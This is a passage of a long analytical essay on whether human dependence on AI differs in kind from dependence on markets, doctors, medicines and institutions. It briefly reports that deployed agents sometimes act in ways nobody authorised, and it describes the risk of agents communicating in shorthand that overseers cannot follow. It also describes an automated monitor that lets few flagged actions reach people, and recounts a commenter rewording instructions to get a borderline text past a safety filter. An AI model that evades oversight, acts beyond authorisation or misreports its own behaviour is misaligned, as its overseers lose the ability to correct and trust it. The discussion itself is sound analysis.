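Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) offer such a repair in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argue that large models are a means for people to use information that other people have gathered, rather than intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, libraries, markets and government bureaucracies. On their account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The kidney patient would then be relying on the doctors who wrote about kidneys, much as she would if she had gone to a library.

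She gets a summary from them. Farrell and colleagues call such summaries lossy, meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and that nobody can reconstruct the original details from them. Prices, election results and official statistics are lossy, and modern societies could not function without them.

Suppose a bushel of wheat costs $6.00 in May and $7.20 in June. A baker in Ohio does not know why. There may have been a drought in Kansas, a war may have closed a port, or a big mill may have started buying more. She raises the price of her bread and bakes less of it, so she uses less wheat now that it is scarce. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let buyers and producers across the whole economy respond to a vast number of changes they know nothing about, because all they need to know is the price.

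The baker also loses a lot of information. She cannot tell from the $7.20 price whether the drought or the war caused it, although knowing would help her guess how long it will last. A hungry family with no money has no effect on the price, and neither does harm that nobody pays for. If growing the bushel released greenhouse gases that will do 50 cents' worth of damage, the wheat is 50 cents too cheap. A carbon tax could add that cost to the price, but, as Farrell and colleagues point out, only a government can impose one.

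Even the term "a bushel of wheat" is a summary of grain that varies in quality. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers would not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers' crops were stored, learned to mix good grain with poor until the mixture just qualified for the better grade, and they kept the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how.

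So the baker acts on the output of a process that nobody can see in full, not even the grain traders, and bakers did so long before computers. Adam Smith noticed something similar in 1776. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay by Schliesser, quotes his remark that the number of people who help to supply a common labourer with his few possessions "exceeds all computation".

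The chatbot's summary also has gaps. According to Farrell and colleagues, large models tend to be most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Many people get a slightly low kidney reading, so the chatbot's answer to the patient is probably accurate. It would be less likely to be accurate if she had only one kidney and took an unusual combination of medicines, but it might be worded just as confidently.

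A familiar kind of dependence can still be disastrous. Farrell and colleagues mention that before the 2008 financial crisis, central banks watched a few key figures and paid little attention to the housing market. The consequences were far worse in China around 1959, when provincial officials reported harvests much larger than the real ones. The central government took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

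People also mistook the older systems for agents. Newspapers report that markets are nervous, and the law treats companies as persons for some purposes. Farrell and colleagues add that storytellers have always passed on information through invented characters, and call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

This part of their argument has held up worst. In March 2025 they wrote that existing systems were very far from the human ability to explore the world and form new goals, and that making models larger would not change this. Companies now run such models as agents, which sometimes act in ways nobody authorised. "Summary" also seems the wrong word when a system proves a theorem that no human had proved. The comparison with libraries and markets fits the kidney patient, because other people had already written down the answer in some form. It fits a mathematician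 with a new proof much less well, because no human has the evidence until somebody checks the proof.

### Checking the checkers

Schliesser argues that governments have been managing opacity for centuries. He takes from Rousseau the example of a ruler who cannot oversee his own officials. Rousseau thought this problem began when government grew from running an estate to running a nation.

Schliesser says that governments have both watched their officials and used censuses and records of births and deeds to make the population easier to observe, and that each method creates new opacity. Suppose a king wants to tax ten thousand farms. If he hires collectors, they may pocket some of the money, and if he sends auditors to check their books, the collectors may bribe the auditors. He could instead set up a land register that lists what each farm owes, but somebody has to keep it, and every farmer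 then has a reason to persuade the clerk that his fields are poor. People also quarrel over the contents of the records and who may use them, so the state needs laws and courts to settle the disputes. Companies have the same trouble, since keeping a mass-produced article up to standard may cost as much as making it.

A hospital that relies on an AI system is in the king's position. It can hire a firm to test the system, but then it has to judge the firm. It can buy a second AI system to watch the first, but Schliesser points out that the second will also be opaque and need people to maintain it.

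The king's auditors may still be worth paying if he loses less money with them than he would without them, even if he doesn't see everything. An extra layer of checking helps if checking is easier than doing the work, and if the checker tends to miss different things from the person who did it. An auditor who compares two columns of figures meets both conditions. A language model that checks another may miss the same things, because both have learned from much the same text.

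Schliesser expects human experts to remain necessary for this reason. He discusses Terence Tao's comparison of an AI proof to a helicopter ride, which takes mathematicians to the destination without showing them the country in between. At the frontier of research, somebody very skilled has to check the answer. Checking gets harder as AI solves the easier problems, because people then know less about the surrounding mathematics. Schliesser concludes that expertise will become more valuable. If he is right, the chain will still end with people who can assess the evidence, as before. But this assumes that enough people will still acquire such expertise when a machine can do most of the work they would have learned from.

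### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a broader case for continuity in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), says the essay quickly became the most influential thing either of them had done. In his Prospect column *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), Ethan Zuckerman explains that they call AI normal but expect it to matter as much as electricity or the internet, neither of which created a new species or forced people to rebuild their laws and politics from nothing.

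Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method in a laboratory, turning it into a product, and getting people to adopt the product. The last two are slow, so they expect AI to take decades to transform most fields. Zuckerman offers radiology as an example. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. By 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and had 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

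In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan grants that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself, but he is interested in the factors besides capability that decide whether people can put it to use. When these factors slow adoption, they matter for dependence, because a hospital that takes twenty years to adopt a system has that long to find out where it fails and to decide which skills its staff must keep.

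The argument applies better to institutions than to individuals, because a person can come to depend on AI much faster than AI changes hospitals. Committees, budgets and lawyers all slow change at the Mayo Clinic. The kidney patient, who had no such constraints, simply opened a web page and typed in her letter, and she could start asking the chatbot about every decision next week.

Slow adoption would not keep dependence shallow in the end either. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets an interview with Narayanan as foreseeing AI systems that act as oracles, to which company heads could hand most or all of their big decisions. If that counts as normal, then calling AI a normal technology does not rule out dependence like that of the water company that could no longer run its own pumps.

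*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Zuckerman is more sympathetic but dislikes the word "normal". When he learned to program more than 40 years ago, the computer did exactly what he told it to, and the mistakes were his own. He finds today's AI systems far less knowable. A review on the legal site Jotwell notes that the essay's argument does not extend to laws against harms AI is already causing.

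### Earlier alarms

People have worried about dependence on new technologies since antiquity. In Plato's dialogue *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells a story in which the god Theuth offers the invention of writing to an Egyptian king as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that it will do the opposite, because people who rely on writing will stop exercising their own memories and will seem to know a great deal while understanding very little. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions about what it means and can only repeat the same words.

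Socrates's complaint about writing, which survives because Plato wrote it down, contains nearly every worry people now have about AI and the mind, including deskilling and the false feeling of understanding. Yet writing turned out to be one of the most valuable aids to human thought.

More recent alarms seem less justified in hindsight. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) describes a 1941 study of hundreds of children by Mary Preston, an American paediatrician. Preston concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared their habit to an alcoholic's. The number of radios Americans owned had risen from 1.5 million in 1923 to 44 million by 1940. Critics in the eighteenth century had feared that novels would cause a reading mania, and the alarm over radio was followed by alarms over comic books, television,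 video games and social media.

Orben describes a four-stage cycle. The public becomes alarmed about a new technology. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory for applying what others learned about the previous technology. Before they reach useful conclusions, a newer technology appears and everyone moves on to it. Orben compares the researchers to Sisyphus, who was condemned to push a boulder up a hill forever.

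A record of false alarms about earlier technologies makes the alarm about AI less likely to be true, but does not show that it is false. Suppose that one in ten alarms about new technologies proves right. Before any evidence about AI is considered, the odds against this alarm are nine to one. If researchers then find evidence that is three times as likely to appear if the alarm is right as if it is wrong, the odds against it fall to three to one, which is a probability of one in four that it is right. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how fairly modest evidence about AI can greatly change an estimate based on past alarms.

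The record of past panics is also less reassuring than it looks, because people call an alarm a panic only if it turned out to be wrong. In the 1920s, some American scientists and doctors warned that adding lead to petrol would poison the public. They were right, so people don't count their warning as a panic, as they do the alarm over comic books. Orben quotes a 1935 article that names the car among the inventions that had frightened parents. Road crashes now kill more than a million people a year worldwide, though those parents were probably worried about something else.

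Other critics of new technologies correctly predicted that people would lose something but misjudged whether the loss was worth it. Socrates was probably correct that people who can write things down memorise less. Few people today can recite a long epic poem, but most do not mind, because writing gave them libraries. The benefits of AI may also turn out to outweigh the losses, but the example of writing cannot establish that without evidence of what people are losing and gaining from AI.

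Orben argues that research comes too late to help, and she does not use her history to dismiss new worries or to justify inaction. She cites David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's bad effects are plain, society has arranged so much around it that changing it is slow and expensive. More recently, a University of Cambridge article quotes her saying that current scientific methods cannot keep pace with digital technology, and that a better system is needed before AI exposes society to more unchecked risk.

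### What trust in experts rests on

The main objection to the argument from familiarity is that people may lack the good reasons for trusting AI that Hardwig's layman is supposed to have for trusting experts. A patient who has never tested a specialist trusts him because a medical board licensed him, other doctors would notice if he were incompetent, she could sue him if he harmed her, and he has treated many patients before. Without these supports, she would just be trusting a stranger. If AI lacks them, it may be reasonable to depend on doctors but not on chatbots, even if both kinds of dependence have the same structure.

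Regulators approve some medical software for a stated purpose, such as finding signs of disease in a scan, but a general-purpose chatbot has nothing like a doctor's licence, even though people ask it the questions they would ask a doctor. Governments could require one, but an examination written for humans would not be enough. An examiner can assume that a human candidate who answers hard questions about kidneys will also notice when a patient has mixed up two letters, but it is not safe to assume this about a language model. The test would therefore have to include many things that nobody thinks of asking a doctor.

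Rivals are easier to find, since several companies sell chatbots and the patient can put her question to two of them in a minute. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If each is wrong one time in ten and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong one time in a hundred. If they always err together, the second opinion doesn't help. Chatbots that learned from much the same text probably fall somewhere in between, but so do two doctors who went to the same medical school. Human experts may be more useful rivals, because they have the knowledge and the motive to expose a chatbot's errors.

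The law already holds companies liable in some cases. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about a refund. That case was simple because the airline had provided the chatbot to answer questions about its own fares. It is harder to say who should pay if the kidney patient follows bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot whose maker tells users not to rely on it for medical decisions. Legislators could settle this without any new technology, and doing so would give companies a strong reason to find out where their systems fail.

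A track record seems to be the easiest kind of support for AI to gain, since millions of people use these systems every day. But good test results are not a track record. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, warns that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. *Prospect* mentions hospital systems for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which often failed in critical real-world use. In February 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a paper that tries to measure the gap between what AI agents can do and what they do reliably. A track record also has to belong to the same person or system that people now rely on. A surgeon who has done 500 operations is the same surgeon at the next one, but a company may have replaced the chatbot that earned the good record with a new version. Companies could keep old versions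 available and publish the failures of each one. It is a further question whether even an excellent record can stand in for understanding, as it does with medicines that work for unknown reasons.

Hardwig's exception for bad motives causes more trouble for this view. For about a day in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up debunked claims about a genocide of white farmers in South Africa in reply to most queries, even ones about the weather. When the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci asked it why, its reply attributed the behaviour to its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company attaches to each user's message. As Prospect points out, this explanation could have been true or a plausible invention. If a patient suspects that a drug company is paying her doctor, a court can question him under oath and examine his bank statements. A chatbot can answer questions,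 unlike the texts Socrates complained about, but its account of its own behaviour comes from the same opaque process as everything else it produces. Users would learn more from a law that made companies publish their system prompts and every change to them.

So most of the missing supports could be built. Farrell and colleagues note that print gained editors, peer review and libel laws, and banking gained deposit insurance, only because people worked for these things over a long time. Orben and Matias suggest borrowing from chemistry, where an independent body ranks products by their potential for harm, which gives manufacturers a reason to develop safer ones. If Collingridge is right, it matters when people start. A hospital can fairly easily insist on a fixed version and a public list of faults before it signs a contract with an AI company, but this will be much harder after it has reorganised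 its wards around a system that changes every few weeks.

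## The view that dependence on AI is new in kind

Some writers think dependence on AI is new in kind, because AI has features that nothing people relied on before had. They doubt that governments can simply extend to AI the licences, audits and liability laws developed for doctors, banks and aircraft. Six such features come up in the debate. The natural test for each is to compare AI with the older technology, profession or institution that comes closest to sharing it.

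### Systems that their makers cannot explain

The best-known claim of novelty comes from Dario Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that developers' lack of understanding of their own models is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Nobody wrote code for how an AI model summarises a financial document in the way that somebody wrote code for tipping the driver in a food delivery app.

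This matters for dependence because most people who don't understand a device rely on someone who does. A driver may know nothing about brakes, but the engineers who designed them can say what every part is for. The engineers who built the kidney patient's chatbot could not explain its advice about ibuprofen in the same way.

Researchers in a field called interpretability are trying to close this gap by studying what happens inside the models. In Amodei's account, they found that most neurons, or small computing units, in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated ideas. They then used a mathematical technique called a sparse autoencoder to pick out combinations of neurons that correspond to single concepts. Anthropic's researchers found over 30 million of these in a medium-sized model, and they think even a small model may contain a billion or more. They have also traced some short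 chains of reasoning. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the concept of Dallas activates the concept of Texas, which together with "capital" activates Austin.

Amodei bet that within five to ten years such methods would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models, as an MRI scan does in a body. If he is right, the makers' ignorance is temporary. He also worried that very powerful systems might arrive before then.

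*The Disappointing Power of Statistics*, an essay by a university teacher of data science, points out that people used steam engines before thermodynamics, vaccination more than a century before immunology, and fermentation thousands of years before microbiology. The steam engine is a weak counterexample to Amodei's claim, since its builder knew what each valve did and lacked only a theory of heat. Fermentation is a better one, because bakers and brewers kept yeast going for millennia without knowing that it was alive. Amodei compares training a model to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species and puts up a trellis but does not decide where each leaf goes. So his claim seems right about machines, but people had long depended on things they grew or bred without understanding them.

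Vacura (2025), in *More than a tool*, also sees a break with earlier machines. He sorts technologies into historical stages by how they come between a person and the world. A dentist using a steel probe feels the tooth rather than the metal in her hand, and a skilled crane operator attends to the load rather than the levers. Even a powerful crane only amplifies what its operator wants. Vacura puts neural networks in a stage of their own because they are partly autonomous, opaque and unpredictable. Horses also have these traits, and farmers and armies depended on them for thousands of years. People have had much less time to become familiar with AI, however, and they also ask it for medical advice.

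### AI that helps to build AI

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued in a June 2026 editorial in *Science* that makers of AI systems may come to understand them even less. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, they want people to keep enough insight into a model to oversee it, though they do not expect anyone to understand every number inside it. They describe three trends that threaten this insight.

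The first reason to consider this dependence new in kind is that AI systems increasingly design and refine other AI systems. Developers can see that the new system performs better, but they know less about how it came to be that way. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity. An engineer who writes the training program herself understands that program, even if she doesn't understand the model it produces. If one AI system writes the program and another reviews it, she may not understand the program either.

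AI companies report that this is already happening, though most of the figures are their own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a study in *Science* described by Fortune (2026), AI wrote about 29% of US programmers' functions in one programming language on the code-sharing site GitHub.

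The share of code written by AI doesn't show who makes the decisions. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports a second Anthropic measure, which rates AI involvement on a scale from none to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a piece of work when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, but did not work with full autonomy in any area measured. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

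AI companies decide what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would also track whether human oversight keeps up. The nonprofit METR has since provided an outside check, after 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's confidential research. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure uncertain and found that AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

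The figures on supervision are better evidence of dependence than the figures on speed. Raj reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any moment in August. An automated monitor screened every action before it happened. The monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of these, or one in 2,000, reached a person. The staff therefore rely on software to decide which of the agents' actions they need to know about. One Anthropic employee wrote of days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

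Engineers have long relied on software to lay out chips with billions of transistors, which nobody could draw or check by hand, and the finished chips run the next generation of design software. But engineers can specify exactly what a chip must compute, and a second program can test the layout against that specification. Nobody can specify as exactly what makes an answer about ibuprofen good, let alone what makes an AI system trustworthy.

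The second trend is that AI agents increasingly communicate with one another. Horvitz and West expect that their messages may drift away from language and reasoning that people can follow, so that the agents work together smoothly but outside observers cannot tell why they act as they do. They call this interactional opacity. Something similar has already happened with share-trading programs. On 6 May 2010, these programs helped drive the US stock market down by about 9% and most of the way back up in little more than half an hour, and regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Regulators could explain it only because exchanges record every order in a standard form. Agents that develop their own shorthand would leave a record that is much harder to read.

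The third is that AI systems which accompany a person for years can build up a detailed picture of that person, including fears and the need to belong, while the person learns little about the system. A family doctor may also know a patient's fears, but after thirty years the patient knows a good deal about the doctor. Advertisers are a closer comparison, since they keep profiles of people who know nothing about them. They use the profiles mainly to choose advertisements, though, whereas a chatbot can draw on what it has stored while someone is asking it whether to leave her husband. (Whether such conversations create a new form of attachment is a separate question.)

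Horvitz and West also worry that people will "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI". Supervisors would then be psychologically dependent on AI, still able to investigate it but no longer inclined to.

### Failures that nobody can trace

When an airliner crashes, investigators recover the flight recorders and may reassemble the wreckage. They work backwards from the damage to the cause, and manufacturers change the design. Schliesser learned about this from George Smith, a philosopher and specialist in turbine failures, and he fears that AI will make learning from failures harder. In his Crooked Timber post, he argues that investigators may be able to show that an LLM's output contributed to a disaster, but not what instructions or internal states led to that output. LLMs have no equivalent of a flight recorder, and he wonders whether anyone could build one at a reasonable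 cost.

Suppose a hospital uses an LLM to write discharge summaries, and one summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy. If the hospital kept the exact input and still has the same version of the model, its investigators can rerun the event a thousand times, which no crash investigator can do. They might find that the summary omits the allergy in 40 runs, but in none when they shorten the nurse's notes. The hospital could then limit the length of the notes. But unless someone finds out why the length matters, nobody can say whether a long list of medicines would cause the same omission.

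Readers of Schliesser's post suggested other sources of evidence. One reader, SusanC, noted that some models write out intermediate steps before answering. When she examined why a safety filter had passed a borderline text, these steps showed her how it had interpreted her instructions and how she could reword them. She accepted that nobody can guarantee such steps will be understandable.

Another reader, D. S. Battistoli, thought LLMs differed from the bureaucracies that Schliesser compares them to, because a ruler could at least send an auditor to find out why officials had acted as they did. He cited a program Amazon trained to judge job applications, which marked down CVs containing terms that referred to women. By his account, Amazon had a good idea which features of its data were to blame, but retraining did not solve the problem and the company abandoned the program. This is a slightly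 odd example of an untraceable failure, since the engineers seem to have traced the cause but could not fix it.

Schliesser thinks LLMs intensify existing governance problems, because organisations that hand part of a procedure to an LLM replace steps that somebody could have inspected. He does not claim that these problems are new in kind. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran replied that earlier computers had made work more transparent, so LLMs reverse a trend. Schliesser answered that computerisation also left behind databases that hardly anyone now knows how to maintain.

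Air travel supports Schliesser's view. Investigators can question a surviving pilot but cannot recover the thoughts of one who died, and no one knows why Malaysia Airlines flight 370 disappeared in 2014 with 239 people on board. Such cases are rare because the industry designs aircraft so that others can find out what went wrong. Smith goes further and holds that if investigators cannot rule out a factor as the cause of a crash, that can be reason enough to guard against it. An AI company that followed his rule would have to guard against very many factors.

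### Handing over the judgement that checks other tools

*The Disappointing Power of Statistics* makes what may be the strongest case that dependence on AI is new in kind. It grants that people have often used things they did not understand, such as aspirin or the aerofoil, the curved shape that gives a wing its lift. But it notes that they used their own judgement to decide how to use them, whereas they want an AI system to do the reasoning for them. When they also ask the system whether a result is sound, they are relying on a tool they do not understand to check itself.

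The kidney patient relies on AI to judge AI if she asks the chatbot how far she can trust chatbots about kidneys. The people who build the systems do the same. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. Claude also reviews every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic estimates that this automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so it can catch bugs that human reviewers missed, even if writer and reviewer share some blind spots.

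This circle has many clean analogues outside engineering, though the essay says it has none in the history of engineering. A king who suspected his chancellor might have had nobody else to ask about the accounts, and Hardwig's layman chooses between experts on the advice of other experts. People also cannot step outside human reasoning to check whether it works.

People can, however, check reasoning against something other than more reasoning of the same sort. If an AI system designs a bridge, engineers can load a test section until it breaks. If it writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a simple program whose rules people fully understand can check it line by line. This circularity is hardest to avoid where results come late or are hard to recognise. Someone who follows a chatbot's advice about her pension may not find out for thirty years whether it was good, and even then she won't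 know how the alternatives would have turned out.

The essay also warns that AI will fill libraries and databases with proofs, designs and explanations whose grounds nobody can retrace. In their work, researchers already treat protein structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold as facts. Laboratories can test any one of these structures, but as the number of predictions grows, people will have to choose which to test, and they may well ask an AI system to choose.

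### One system for nearly everything

Jonathan, an operations researcher who commented on Schliesser's post, builds mathematical models for decision-makers and says each type of model is harder to explain than the last. With a traditional planning model, an expert can trace how the inputs produced the result. With an ordinary machine-learning model, the expert can at least say that developers trained it to answer one question and measured how well it did. But users ask an LLM to solve problems that nobody specifically trained it for, and the company may not disclose what goals it trained the model towards.

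These problems range so widely that Anthropic's Economic Index report (2026) sorts conversations with a single product into personal, educational and work use. This range makes it harder to know when to rely on the system. If the kidney patient has asked the same chatbot about recipes, train times and a letter to her landlord, and it has been right every time, she may reasonably feel that she can trust it. But those answers are weak evidence that it is right about kidneys. People seldom make this mistake with a good plumber, because they usually ask a plumber only about plumbing.

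LLMs give advice, which electricity does not, although electricity serves more purposes than any chatbot and a long power cut would do more damage than the loss of every LLM. Search engines are a closer comparison, since people have put every sort of question to them for a quarter of a century, but until recently they mostly sent people to pages by identifiable authors. The village priest is closer still. In many places he was the only educated person for miles, and his parishioners depended on this one opaque adviser for nearly everything, including their health, marriages and quarrels with neighbours. But each village had its own priest, whereas a single LLM can advise people in many places.

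### Changes without notice

A chatbot can also change while people are using it. Jonathan complains that companies alter the training of their LLMs, or the software around them, without warning and in ways that significantly change the results. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou tested for such changes in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). In the first draft of their study, they asked two versions of GPT-4 whether each of a series of numbers was prime. The March 2023 version answered correctly 97.6% of the time, and the June version 2.4%.

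Narayanan and Kapoor then pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "not prime", and neither answer seemed to come from any calculation. The model had probably not become worse at arithmetic, but for someone who relied on its answers to such questions, the update had reversed almost all of them. OpenAI had announced the new version but not this change, which it may not have known about. Unlike a drug company, which can list the new ingredients when it alters a pill, an AI company cannot list everything a retrained model will do differently.

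Suppliers could change other products remotely well before chatbots existed. Until May 2000, the US government deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' e-readers because the seller had not held the rights. The most serious case is probably the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose software could push its nose down. Boeing left this software out of the pilots' manual, and 346 people died in two crashes.

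This difference depends more on how companies sell AI than on AI itself. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a person who downloads such a model can keep using the same version for as long as she has a computer that can run it. Businesses that pay for access can often choose a specific version and use it until the company retires it. Someone who opens a chatbot on her phone usually gets whatever version the company is running that day.

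### Shared errors and outages

If ten thousand patients consult the same chatbot, a single flaw can mislead everyone whose question touches it, whereas ten thousand doctors would mostly make different mistakes. Consulting several companies' chatbots helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when the models came from different companies. A second opinion from another model may therefore become less independent as models improve.

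Mass outages are easier to notice than shared errors. In 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority acted against the service on privacy grounds. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used GitHub activity to compare programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of more than 8,000 people, the Italians' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Searches for ways to get around the block also rose, so many users may have spent those two days restoring their access rather than learning to work without ChatGPT.

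Their later analysis of more than 36,000 people had different results. Less experienced programmers in Italy wrote more and better code for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Neither result suggests that programmers were helpless without ChatGPT. But the service was only four months old when Italy lost it, and people had hardly had time to become dependent. Researchers would learn much more from a similar block now, when AI writes most of the code at some companies.

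Technologies failed many people at once long before AI. Thalidomide, a drug that doctors prescribed for morning sickness, harmed thousands of babies in dozens of countries around 1960. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks on the same morning. Those computers displayed a blue screen, so people knew something was wrong, but a chatbot that starts to give slightly worse advice shows no such sign.

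### Seven things people depend on

The table compares a language model with six older things that people depend on. The entries describe typical cases, and some are matters of judgement.

| | Makers cannot explain it | Failures hard to trace | Takes over judgement used to check tools | Serves nearly every domain | Can change without notice | Many users share errors or outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
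| Calculator | No | No | No | No | No | Only if a design is faulty |
| Satellite navigation | No | Rarely | Only about routes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Medicine | Sometimes | Often, in a single patient | No | No | Rarely, as regulators control changes | Yes, through side effects and shortages |
| Airliner | No | Rarely | Partly, through the autopilot | No | Rarely, but the 737 MAX did | Yes, within one model |
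| Physician | Yes, in that nobody can fully explain a mind | Partly | Yes, within medicine | No | Partly | Mostly not, apart from errors in training |
| Bank | Partly | Partly, though it keeps records | Partly, through financial advice | No | Partly, as laws often require notice | Yes, in a crisis |
| Language model | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the user keeps a fixed version | Yes |

No single feature is unique to AI if we compare it with people and institutions as well as technologies. A physician's mind is opaque, banks fail together, and village priests advised on nearly everything. Among technologies, the features most likely to be new are that a language model takes over general reasoning, including the reasoning people would use to check it, and that it does so in nearly every field. It is also new for the makers of a machine not to understand how it works, though people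 used yeast long before they understood it. Earlier technologies also changed without notice and failed for many users at once.

Only the language model has all six features, though that proves little by itself, because almost anything looks unique on a list drawn up with it in mind. The combination matters because some of the features make others more dangerous. Suppose an update makes a widely used model slightly understate the risk of ibuprofen for people with weak kidneys. The company doesn't notice, since it cannot list everything the update changed. The patient checks the model's answer with her pharmacist, who looks it up with the same model. She then calls the clinic, where a nurse reads her an answer drafted by software that also runs on that model, so she believes she has three separate opinions when all of them came from one source.

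## Can tested reliability replace understanding?

If an update made a language model understate ibuprofen's risk to the kidneys, someone could discover the problem by looking inside the new version to see what had changed, or by asking it a few thousand questions about kidneys and checking the answers. Checking answers is far easier. If it is also enough, people can treat a language model like a medicine that works for unknown reasons, and much of the worry about opacity goes away.

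### Medicines that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London defended this position for medical AI in a 2019 essay. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and had used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century while it remained uncertain how it worked. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both drugs because they had evidence that patients got better.

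London thinks the demand for explanations suits fields like bridge-building, where engineers know nearly all the causes that matter. Medical theories are much less certain. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail, although each had a theory behind it. Some theories have done harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, and they gave up the belief only after a series of trials. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because its doctors can follow it, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result. London argues that, unless something offsets that harm, a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice".

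He thinks hospitals need more than a good score before they trust a system. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the tasks it has been tested on, much as a drug's licence names the conditions it treats. He also wants testers to try each system on several datasets, compare it with ordinary care in trials on real patients, and keep checking it after hospitals adopt it.

A case that London discusses shows why that restriction matters. Rich Caruana and his colleagues studied systems that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, and found that the systems rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than average. The hospitals had been sending asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the predictions to decide who could go home might have discharged some of the patients in most danger. Caruana's team preferred a less accurate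 model that doctors could read and correct. London replies that the prediction was right about who dies under the usual care, and that the mistake would be using it to decide who can safely go without that care. That is true, but someone has to notice the difference first. Caruana's team noticed it because they could read the rules in a simpler model trained on the same records.

The kidney patient's chatbot does badly by London's standard. A company that sells one chatbot for every purpose is roughly like a drug company that sells one pill for every illness.

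### Conditions for trusting an opaque process

Durán and Formanek (2018) make a more general argument in *Grounds for trust*. They start from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the person does not know how the process works. Goldman compares such a process to an espresso machine. If a reliable machine made a good cup today, it will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine gives little reason to expect another.

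Durán and Formanek apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism. A scientist may believe a simulation's results without going through its steps, as long as the simulation reliably gives trustworthy results. Unlike Goldman, they also require that a scientist who relies on a method of checking the simulation be able to give reasons for thinking that method reliable. This produces a chain of checks on checks, and they admit they cannot say where it ends.

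They list four grounds for calling a simulation reliable:

- Verification establishes that the program correctly solves the equations its authors meant it to solve.
- Validation compares the results with measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis asks whether models built in different ways agree. One team, for example, ran two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represented individual people and their contacts, while the other followed the movement of whole populations.
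- The last two sources of support are a history of successes and failures and the judgement of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts have their quirks.

That last item contains two of the four grounds, and both matter for chatbots.

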